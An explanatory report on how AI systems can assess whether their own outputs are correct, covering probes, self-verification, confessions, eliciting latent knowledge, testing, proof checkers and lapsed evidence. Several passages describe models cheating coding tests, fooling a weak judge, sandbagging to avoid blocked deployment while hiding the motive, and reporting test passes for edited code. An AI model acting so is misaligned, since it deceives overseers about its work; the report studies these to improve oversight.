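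These hallucination rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. They can therefore be much higher than the chance that an answer is wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines about 9%. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57% (12/21), though only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong (12/91). A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

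The rate also can't show whether a model that guesses has misjudged its chances or judged them correctly and answered anyway. Training often encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and no answer earn 0, guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if a wrong answer loses one point, and more than 90% sure if a wrong answer loses nine. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, not compliance with a specification, but a coding agent faces the same choice when it can either report success or say it isn't sure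 its code handles ties correctly.

### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. To build a correctness probe, researchers record the activations *h* for many outputs that they know to be right or wrong. For the simplest kind of probe, they then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) predicts which outputs were right, where σ is the same logistic function as in reward models.

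A probe can also follow a solution as it develops. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* trains a probe to predict how often the model will reach a correct answer from a given point in a solution. To get the training label for that point, the model continues from it many times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach a correct answer. If the share drops from 80% to 0% after one step, the model probably went wrong in that step.

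Probes predict correctness fairly well. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for the larger Qwen3-14B. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. But a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right. If 86% of its answers are correct, a probe that always outputs 86% will score about 0.12.

Another common measure, AUROC, compares every correct answer with every incorrect one. It is the share of these pairs in which the probe scores the correct answer higher, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect probe. AUROC can also make a probe look better than it is. If half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct, a probe that detects only whether a question is hard would have an AUROC of 0.81. Yet it would give every answer to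 the same question the same score, so it could not distinguish the `<=` function from the `<` function.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a solution, before the model had committed to an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right. Across different questions, they added little to predictions that already accounted for the question's difficulty, the solution's length and the model's confidence in its words. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for compliance.

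A model may not use the information that a probe finds. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model's activations ranked the correct answer highest while the model systematically failed to output it. Developers can use a probe's score as evidence, but the model receives that score only if they feed it back.

### Having the model check its own work

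The obvious use of this information is to have the model review its answer, but early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on reasoning problems often fell when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Without that help, a model could change a right answer to a wrong one as easily as it could fix a mistake.

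*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with mathematical proofs. When the researchers asked a model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the model to assess its own proofs.

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. Mathematical experts gave each proof a score *s* of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal one. The verifier listed the issues it found and predicted a score *s*′, and its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. It could still get full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score while inventing the flaws. So Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported issues existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement.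 The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

Next they had the model write a proof followed by its own assessment. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%:

reward = 0.76*s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × (meta-verifier's rating)

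Here *s* is the verifier's score and *s*′ is the one the model gave itself. With a full rating from the meta-verifier, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A model that has written a hopeless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it says the proof fails and 0 if it says the proof succeeds. Better proofs always receive a higher reward, so failing on purpose gains the model nothing.

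Unlike the Brier score, this reward doesn't encourage the model to report a probability. If the model thinks its proof has a 60% chance of getting 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting 0, it does best by claiming 1. That earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, compared with 50% for claiming 0.5 and 40% for claiming 0. The model may therefore claim complete success even when it has considerable doubt.

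The trained model could tell its better proofs from its worse ones. For each of a set of difficult olympiad problems, it wrote 32 proofs, revised them, and picked the one it rated highest. Those picks scored well above the average proof, although the scores came from the team's own verifier. The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematical experts graded them. The model solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It wrote 64 proofs for each competition problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed every check. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof.

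Later systems use the same approach. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses it with up to 128 proofs per problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think with separate parts for generating, verifying and revising. Aletheia extended the method from olympiad problems to research mathematics. The paper also cites a 2025 pipeline that reached gold-medal level by having publicly available models check and revise proofs. The 2023 finding evidently applied only to the models and methods of the time.

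### When checking is easier than producing

Self-checking works best when an output is easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of 4,087 takes some searching, while confirming that 61 × 67 = 4,087 takes one multiplication. But when a model recalls an obscure date without access to other sources, it has to check the date with the same memory that supplied it.

A reported flaw is much easier to confirm than a report of no flaws. For example, a checker needs only one pair of lists with a tie to show that the `<` version of a merge function fails, but it needs an argument that covers every possible pair to show that the `<=` version complies.

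Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If no analysis turned up a confirmed flaw, the proof got a label of 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with the experts.

Repeated checks can find flaws that a single check would usually miss. If each check has an independent 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that 64 checks all miss it is 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one, and the next verifier will be trained on automatic labels that mark proofs with that flaw as correct.

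Whether a check repeats the original error depends largely on what caused the error. Suppose a model writes 100 merge functions and 20 are faulty. In ten of these, it interpreted clause 2 correctly but typed the wrong operator. In the other ten, it misread clause 2 and treated the order of ties as irrelevant. When the model reviews all 100, it catches nine of the wrong operators, but it misreads clause 2 again and approves all ten functions based on that misreading. If it also approves all 80 correct functions, 80 of the 91 it approves comply, or about 88%. A second review that catches the last wrong operator raises this only to 80 of 90, or 89%, and further reviews don't raise it any more.

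The check can get past 89% only if it uses something the first attempt lacked. For example, the model could run the function on lists with ties, or give it to a checker that reads clause 2 differently. Otherwise, the model is like the judges that Kim and colleagues studied, which marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

### Confessions

In Ghosh's coding tests, models disclosed every cheat when asked, but AISI found that models often didn't. To make disclosure more reliable, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

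A separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. Its score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and can earn a second reward by admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the first sentence had 11 words. In its confession, the model then reported that it had failed to meet the length requirement.

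Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model will usually find it easier to confess honestly than to fool the confession's reward model, even though that reward model can make mistakes. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. But once the model has used the trick, it can easily point to the line of code that cheats, and a judge can easily confirm it. If a denial convinces the judge half the time and an admission convinces it more often, training will favour the admission.

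OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, and the judge got worse at spotting violations. Although the same judge scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its violations.

In other tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. The model would then have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions half the time, or 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time.

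According to OpenAI, almost all of the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it also means that a report of full compliance mostly shows that the model didn't notice a mistake. A model that wrote `<` because it never thought about ties will sincerely report that it met clause 2. An admission is still strong evidence that something went wrong.

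The argument from Barak and colleagues is also weaker when the model reports no flaws. When the model admits a flaw, the judge knows where to look. To check a report of no flaws, the judge has to examine the whole output, which may be as hard as grading it. If the model knows about a flaw that the judge would never find, it may get as much reward for denying the flaw as for admitting it.

Barak and colleagues later studied how an improved version of the training changes confessions. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to state that it had failed a specific requirement, and less likely to express only uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. Results seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, deliberately doing badly, where the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so because a high score would have stopped its deployment.

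The same researchers compared how well a monitor, a second model that looks for particular behaviour, worked with confessions and with the model's written reasoning. In many tests the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Many of these tests weren't about wrongdoing, so they didn't suit confessions well. Confessions also have a fixed format, and Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question honestly but leave out a problem that the questions don't cover.

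### Eliciting latent knowledge

Calibration training, self-assessment and confessions all require something to score the model's report. If the scorer knows less than the model, training may teach the model to report what the scorer would believe, even when the model has information that suggests otherwise. Christiano and colleagues described this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" refers to facts that the people asking the questions can't observe themselves.

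Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a precise form. One of their examples is a model that learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, two policies earn full reward:

- say whether the code is correct
- say whether the engineer would call it correct

They differ only on code with flaws the engineer would miss, and the training data includes no such code. Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows the engineer's judgement an *evaluation simulator*.

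Here, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable given what it observes. A sufficiently capable system with enough information will be truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. But developers can only reward answers that their evaluator believes are true.

Friedl and colleagues call a system "robustly capable" if it acts optimally under every change to its environment. They prove that every such system will be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Say the engineer labels 1,000 merge functions and wrongly approves 20 that reverse ties. An honest system that notices the reversed ties agrees with 980 of the labels, while a simulator agrees with all 1,000. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the system can't predict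 them.

Their impossibility theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the simulator. So no method based only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

The proofs assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "ties keep their order" means the same to both. They also assume that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes, that questions ask for the value of a variable, and that the system answers with its single best guess, not a probability. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the answer doesn't influence the facts it is about, and that the best way to answer depends on how the world is.

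The impossibility theorem establishes that there is a risk, but not how large it is. Real training methods favour some systems over others, and they may happen to favour honest ones, for instance if it is simpler to represent whether code works than to represent both the code and the engineer. Developers could also use a probe to examine the model's activations as well as its behaviour. But a probe trained on the engineer's labels may pick out the activations that represent her opinion instead of those that represent whether the code works, and nobody could tell which it had found from those labels.

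This is close to existing practice. Shao and colleagues based their system's reward for self-assessment on how well it predicted the verifier's score, so an evaluation simulator would have earned the full reward. The experts' grades suggest that the verifier was accurate enough on competition problems that this didn't matter much. But if a proof had flaws that the verifier couldn't detect, the same training would favour calling it complete.

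### A predictor with no stake in the answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Predictor as part of a system called Scientist AI. The Predictor learns to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, instead of learning from an evaluator's approval.

Before training, a process called contextualization turns most of the source text into records of who claimed what. The data includes "The engineer wrote that this function complies" as an event, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the separate statement "This function complies" is true. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven results enter the data as facts. A user can therefore ask the Predictor about the function itself, whereas an evaluation simulator in effect answers a question about the engineer.

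Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing that happens because of a prediction can affect the training. The Predictor never gets a reward for pleasing a user or bringing about some outcome, so Bengio and colleagues call it disinterested. A separate program withholds any prediction that the Predictor estimates would be too dangerous to release.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours them.

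The proposal doesn't fully avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI (Ward is an author of both papers). The impossibility theorem concerns training on an evaluator's judgements, which the Predictor avoids, but a fixed dataset can be ambiguous in a similar way. If the engineer was right about every function in the data, a Predictor that treats "this function complies" as meaning "an engineer would approve this function" fits the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues rely on the wider pattern of evidence to determine what such statements mean. They describe what contextualization has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

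Their argument also measures safety against the best estimate that the data allows, which may be wrong. If the data contains too little about ties, the Predictor could honestly give the `<` function a high probability of complying, and the proof does not cover harm from such honest mistakes.

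## What do tests and proofs add?

A system that is unsure how its function handles ties can run it on inputs that contain them. One failed test shows that the function doesn't comply with the specification, but passed tests are harder to interpret because they cover only the inputs tried.

### Passed tests and failure rates

Suppose a merge function gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs, and a developer tries it on 100 inputs drawn at random. Each test passes with probability 0.99, so all 100 pass with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. It takes 299 tests to bring that probability down to 5%. If all 299 pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that a function with a failure rate of 1% or higher would pass them all at most 5% of the time. The probability that this function's failure rate is below 1% also depends on how common bad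 functions are, so it may not be 95%. As a rule of thumb, *n* passes with no failures put the failure rate below 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so getting it below one in a million takes about three million tests.

The calculation assumes that the developer draws the test inputs independently, and from the same distribution as the inputs the function will receive in use. Say each test merges two lists of ten payments, and each payment gets a random day of the year. About 24% of the tests will contain a tie between the lists, so if the tests check the order of tied payments, ten of them will catch the `<` version about 94% of the time. If each payment instead gets a random second of the year, only about one test in 300,000 will contain a tie, and the `<` version will almost certainly pass all 299. The developer's conclusion is true for such inputs, since the function fails on far fewer than 1% of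 them. But if the bank's exports give only the day, that failure rate doesn't show how often the function will fail on them.

The developer also has to choose the function before drawing the tests. If a model writes 20 functions that each fail on 1% of inputs, and submits the first to pass the same kind of 299-test run, it has a 64% chance of finding one that passes. Somebody also has to supply the right answer for each test. A model that misread clause 2 will write the wrong order into its tests.

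*S* requires the right result on every input, so a function that fails even very rarely does not comply. How strongly 299 passes support compliance depends on how often faulty functions fail. If all faulty functions fail on at least 1% of the test inputs, the passes have a likelihood ratio of at least 20 and raise a 30% chance of compliance to about 90%. If instead half of them fail on 1% of the inputs and the other half fail so rarely that they pass all 299 tests, the ratio is only 1.9 and the chance rises to 45%. Developers can get some idea of which case applies by deliberately inserting faults and counting how many the tests catch.

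### Checking one output at a time

A user with two bank accounts may not care whether the function works on every input, as long as this year's merged list is right. In that case, a second program can check the list. Before the merge, it labels each payment with its list and position. Afterwards, it confirms that each label appears exactly once, then compares neighbouring payments in the merged list. The date must never go backwards, and when two dates are equal, the first list's payments must come first and payments from the same list must keep their order. With a saved copy of the inputs for clause 4, these checks cover all of *S* for that one run. They would catch the `<` version the first time the two lists had a tie.

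Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this idea as program checking. A checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer. It must almost always accept if the program is right on all inputs, and almost always reject if the answer to this input is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. They also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that computes the answer, so that it couldn't redo the calculation and repeat the same mistake. A merge checker can't meet that requirement, because reading the lists takes about as long as merging them. To be independent of the program, it has to work differently.

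Checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) is much faster than computing it by the usual method, which takes *n*³ multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices. Suppose a system claims that *AB* = *C*. In a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, the checker picks a column *r* of random 0s and 1s, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* is the true product, *A*(*Br*) always equals *Cr*.

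For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the system has written 8 instead of 7. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | reject |

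Half of the choices of *r* expose the error, and at least half will do so for any wrong *C* of any size. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in some column *j*. If every entry of *r* except the *j*-th is fixed, changing the *j*-th from 0 to 1 changes at least one of the numbers in *Dr*, so at most one of the two choices can make that number zero. The checker accepts only if all of *Dr* is zero, so it rejects at least one of the two.

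Each round therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2, so the probability that 20 rounds with fresh random columns all miss it is at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, just under one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra*, a 2014 paper, combines methods of this kind with interactive proofs to check other results about matrices.

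The guarantee is the same whether the wrong matrix came from a slip, a memory fault or a system trained for months to fool the checker, as long as the system didn't know the random columns in advance. If it did, and *n* is greater than 20, it could always construct a wrong matrix that passes, because each row of *D* would have to satisfy only 20 equations in more than 20 unknowns, and such equations always have a nonzero solution. A language model that writes *C* and then makes up its own "random" columns gets no guarantee either. The columns should come from a random number generator after the model has given its final answer.

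A learned grader offers no comparable guarantee, because training can move the system towards outputs that the grader misjudges. Freivalds' check chooses its columns at random, so training can't find a wrong matrix that reliably passes. Selecting from many outputs still raises the chance that a wrong one passes, but that chance can be calculated. If a system submits a million wrong matrices, there is up to a 61% chance that at least one passes 20 rounds. Ten more rounds cut this to about 0.1%.

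Repeating a check with fresh random choices also works for more than arithmetic. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a protocol for convincing experts that one has a proof of a theorem while revealing almost nothing about the proof. The experts spot-check a tiny part of an encrypted proof. For more confidence, they can ask for a newly encrypted version and check again.

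### Models that prove their answers

Some answers are hard to check unless the system supplies more than the answer itself. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is right, in one or more rounds of questions. The verifier is a short program that people write for the task and prove sound. This means that for every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever the model does, even if it has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

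Their experiment used the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 84 and 30 and the model answers 6. It gives −1 and 3 as its proof, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no proof would have worked, because adding integer multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. Here *s* is 0, so the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

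Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model is slightly less accurate than the first, but for 96% of the pairs its answer comes with a guarantee. With the first model, a user knows that about one answer in 500 is wrong but can't tell which. A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because about two thirds of the 4% of the last model's attempts that the verifier rejected had the right answer with a faulty proof.

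In the reinforcement learning stage, the model was rewarded when the verifier accepted. Unlike a reward model, a sound verifier does not overrate any output by more than the margin *s*, so more acceptances here mean more correct answers. Amit and colleagues regard the now common training of language models on "verifiable rewards" as an implementation of their method. But the guarantee comes from the verifier, and many graders called verifiers are ordinary test suites that a model can pass by recognising the tests.

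*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers, and explores learned ones instead. The verifier in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) is also a model, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Learned verifiers can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a verifier, such as judging an essay, but training one to resist deception doesn't prove that it will. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most of this work uses the verifier to train a model, whereas a self-proving model has to convince its fixed verifier every time it answers.

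### What an imperfect "yes" tells an agent

Freivalds' check can accept a wrong answer, so passing it is fallible evidence that an answer is correct. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) analyzes how strongly such evidence supports a conclusion. It considers the agent that runs the check, which may be a robot or a program, so the analysis applies directly to a system judging its own output.

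Halpern and Pucella start from a problem with the standard logic of knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the agent would know all of them, including whether any given merge function complies with a precise *S*. The framework of algorithmic knowledge avoids this by giving each agent an algorithm for answering questions. The agent algorithmically knows a claim if the algorithm returns "yes", and the claim is true if the algorithm is sound. They ask what a "yes" means when the algorithm makes random choices and sometimes errs.

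Their answer uses an *evidence space*, which consists of a set of competing hypotheses, a set of possible observations, and for each hypothesis *h* the probability μ<sub>*h*</sub>(*ob*) of each observation *ob* if *h* is true. It doesn't include any probability for the hypotheses themselves. The weight of evidence that an observation gives to *h* is

*w*(*ob*, *h*) = μ<sub>*h*</sub>(*ob*) / (the sum of μ<sub>*h*′</sub>(*ob*) over all hypotheses *h*′)

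Suppose Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. His algorithm tosses it once and answers "yes, double-headed" if it lands heads. A double-headed coin gives a "yes" with probability 1 and a fair coin with probability 1/2, so a "yes" gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, while a "no" gives it a weight of 0. With two hypotheses, the weight *w* = *L*/(*L* + 1) is the likelihood ratio *L* put on a scale from 0 to 1, and *L* is 2 for Bob's "yes".

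Often the agent knows only a limit on the error rate. Halpern and Pucella's example is a randomised test for prime numbers, which always answers "yes" for a prime and answers "yes" at most half the time for any other number. The exact rate depends on the number, so they use a set of probabilities for each hypothesis and calculate the lowest and highest weights. Here, a "yes" gives the hypothesis that the number is prime a weight of at least 2/3. For a particular number, though, it may be mathematically impossible not to be prime, and it seems odd to ask how probable a "yes" would be if the number weren't prime. Halpern and Pucella therefore let the agent consider "impossible possible worlds", in which the usual laws of arithmetic fail. A system that is unsure whether a particular merge function complies needs a similar method.

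An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable if it answers "yes" with probability at least α when the claim is true and at most β when it is false. Its "yes" has a weight as evidence of at least α/(α + β). One round of Freivalds' check is (1, 1/2)-reliable, so a "yes" has a weight of at least 2/3. After 20 rounds, the weight is more than 0.999999.

The word "whenever" means that the bounds must hold for every output, not just on average. The earlier grader's rates of 90% and 20% are averages, so they don't guarantee a weight of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the grader always passes any kind of faulty output, β is 1 and the guaranteed weight falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The ten tests without ties always pass both the `<=` and the `<` function, so at best they are (1, 1)-reliable, with a guaranteed weight of 1/2, which favours neither hypothesis.

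As with a reward model's pass, the prior probability *p* still matters. After a "yes" with weight *w*, the probability of the claim is

*wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*))

With a weight of 0.999 and a prior probability of 1%, this comes to about 91%. An agent with no prior can instead work out how low the prior could be before it should stop relying on the answer. To be 99% sure of a matrix product after 20 rounds, a system must have started with at least about a 1 in 10,600 chance that the answer was right. A competent system would easily meet this condition, but one that submits random matrices would not.

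### What a proof in Lean establishes

A proof can cover every pair of lists, which testing can't. For the `<=` function, the proof is by induction on the total number of payments. If one list is empty, the result is the other list, which is already in order. Otherwise, the function takes the earlier of the two lists' first payments, or the first list's payment if they tie. Because both lists arrive in date order, no remaining payment is earlier than the one taken, and any with the same date belongs after it. The rest of the merge involves one fewer payment, so it is correct by the induction hypothesis. For the `<` function, the proof fails when there is a tie, because the function takes the second list's payment and clause 2 requires the first list's.

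People and language models both make mistakes in such arguments. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final checking and accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

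This matters more as AI systems produce proofs that few people can follow. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes the AI-generated refutation that OpenAI released that month with a machine-checked Lean proof. Anthropic also has a refutation, a preprint with Claude as its author. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites that preprint with a link to Anthropic's repository of formal mathematics.

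A reader who wants to know whether a result is true can rely on Lean's kernel to check the steps of a Lean proof, but still has to read the statement. A formal statement about the speed of an algorithm has to define what counts as one step. Theorists have known since the 1970s that a machine can solve 3-SAT very quickly if it can multiply and divide integers of any length in a single step. A theorem that used this definition could have a correct Lean proof and still have no bearing on the hypothesis. In this case, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the result doesn't rest on one formal statement.

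Reading a theorem's statement includes checking the axioms its proof depends on, because someone could add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial. Lean can list all of these axioms. The proof also has to be about the code that is delivered. If a model proves its merge function correct in Lean and then delivers a Python translation, the theorem doesn't cover the translation.

The kernel itself could have a bug, and so could any program used to check it. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes that an error in a verifier could lead it to wrongly certify itself. People can run the same proof through a second kernel written by someone else. A false theorem would then have to get past both, which is much less likely unless they share a bug. A hardware fault could also turn a rejection into an acceptance, but this is unlikely to happen again on another computer.

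### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. If the program runs on an abstract machine, the premises are true by definition and the conclusion is certain. On a real computer, the program depends on a processor, a compiler and an operating system. The only evidence that these behave as the premises require comes from observation, which leaves room for error.

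Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer was attacking a claim that people working on verification did not make, since those people knew their proofs were about models of machines. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that the gap between a mathematical model and what it represents exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer's calculations can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but it would be foolish to build the bridge without them.

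Fetzer was right about what a proof can guarantee, and real programs have failed in the way he described. In 2006, the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported a bug in a Java search function that he had based on a textbook program with a correctness proof. The proof treated integers as unlimited. On lists of about a billion items, the sum of two positions exceeded Java's largest integer, and the program crashed. Bloch warned that many sorting programs that work by merging had the same bug.

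Proofs can still help predict what machines do. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler. One of them, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for most of its code. After about six years of computing time, they had found wrong results only in the parts without a proof. Testing was needed to show that the proof had removed a class of errors.

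Fetzer's argument applies whether a person or a machine does the judging, but it depends on what is being judged. A proof can settle whether the text of a function satisfies *S* under the rules of its programming language, because that is a mathematical question. Whether the user's laptop will produce the right list tomorrow is an empirical question. Checking the actual output is better for that, because a check of the finished list or matrix can catch errors caused by a faulty chip as well as a faulty program. The check also runs on a physical machine, but it misses the error only if something goes wrong with the check too.

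### Evidence that has lapsed

Even a perfect check applies only to what it examined. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still in the agent's context, the text it works from, and is still true of the old draft, but the new draft has not been checked.

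Coding agents can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent runs 299 tests on its merge function, then tidies the code, changing `<=` to `<`. If it then reports that all the tests passed, the report describes the earlier version of the function. A Lean proof written before the edit would have the same problem, since its theorem would also be about the earlier version.

Alglave and Cousot define this kind of lapse. The agent's work forms a sequence of events, some of which are witnesses for claims. For example, the form check is a witness for the claim that the form is complete. A witness is current if no later event has invalidated it. It is stale if a later event has invalidated it and no current witness has replaced it. Before the agent may mark the draft as ready, the picture check, the form check and Oma's confirmation must all be current for that draft.

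The example also includes a faulty rule that ignores which draft a check was for, so the system can derive "the new draft is ready" from checks on the old one. A neural network can produce either that message or the correct one from exactly the same context. The safeguard rejects the message about the new draft because nothing supports it. The new draft may still be fine, and the system's rules don't imply otherwise, but its status is unknown until there is a new check.

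Somebody has to decide which changes invalidate which evidence. Alglave and Cousot leave this to the developers of each application. For code, a simple policy is to store a fingerprint of the file with each test result and discard the result if the fingerprint changes. This will sometimes force an agent to rerun tests after correcting a comment, which does little harm. It will also miss changes outside the file, such as an update to a library the code depends on, or input lists that no longer arrive in date order.

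In Alglave and Cousot's model, the world can also change without leaving any event in the agent's record. They prove that a sound safeguard may accept only if every possible situation that matches its observations passes the checks. Suppose its observations show that the tests passed but not whether anyone has edited the file since. Unless it can rule out a harmful edit in some other way, it has to refuse, even if the function still complies.

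## Does an AI system make judgements that could be knowledge?

An agent can run tests on its merge function and even prove a theorem about it, but most accounts of knowledge also require the knower to believe the claim. So far this report has treated the model's verdict as its belief. That can't be right in general, because a thermometer can give the correct temperature every time, and hardly anyone would say it knows how warm it is.

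### Three candidates for the belief

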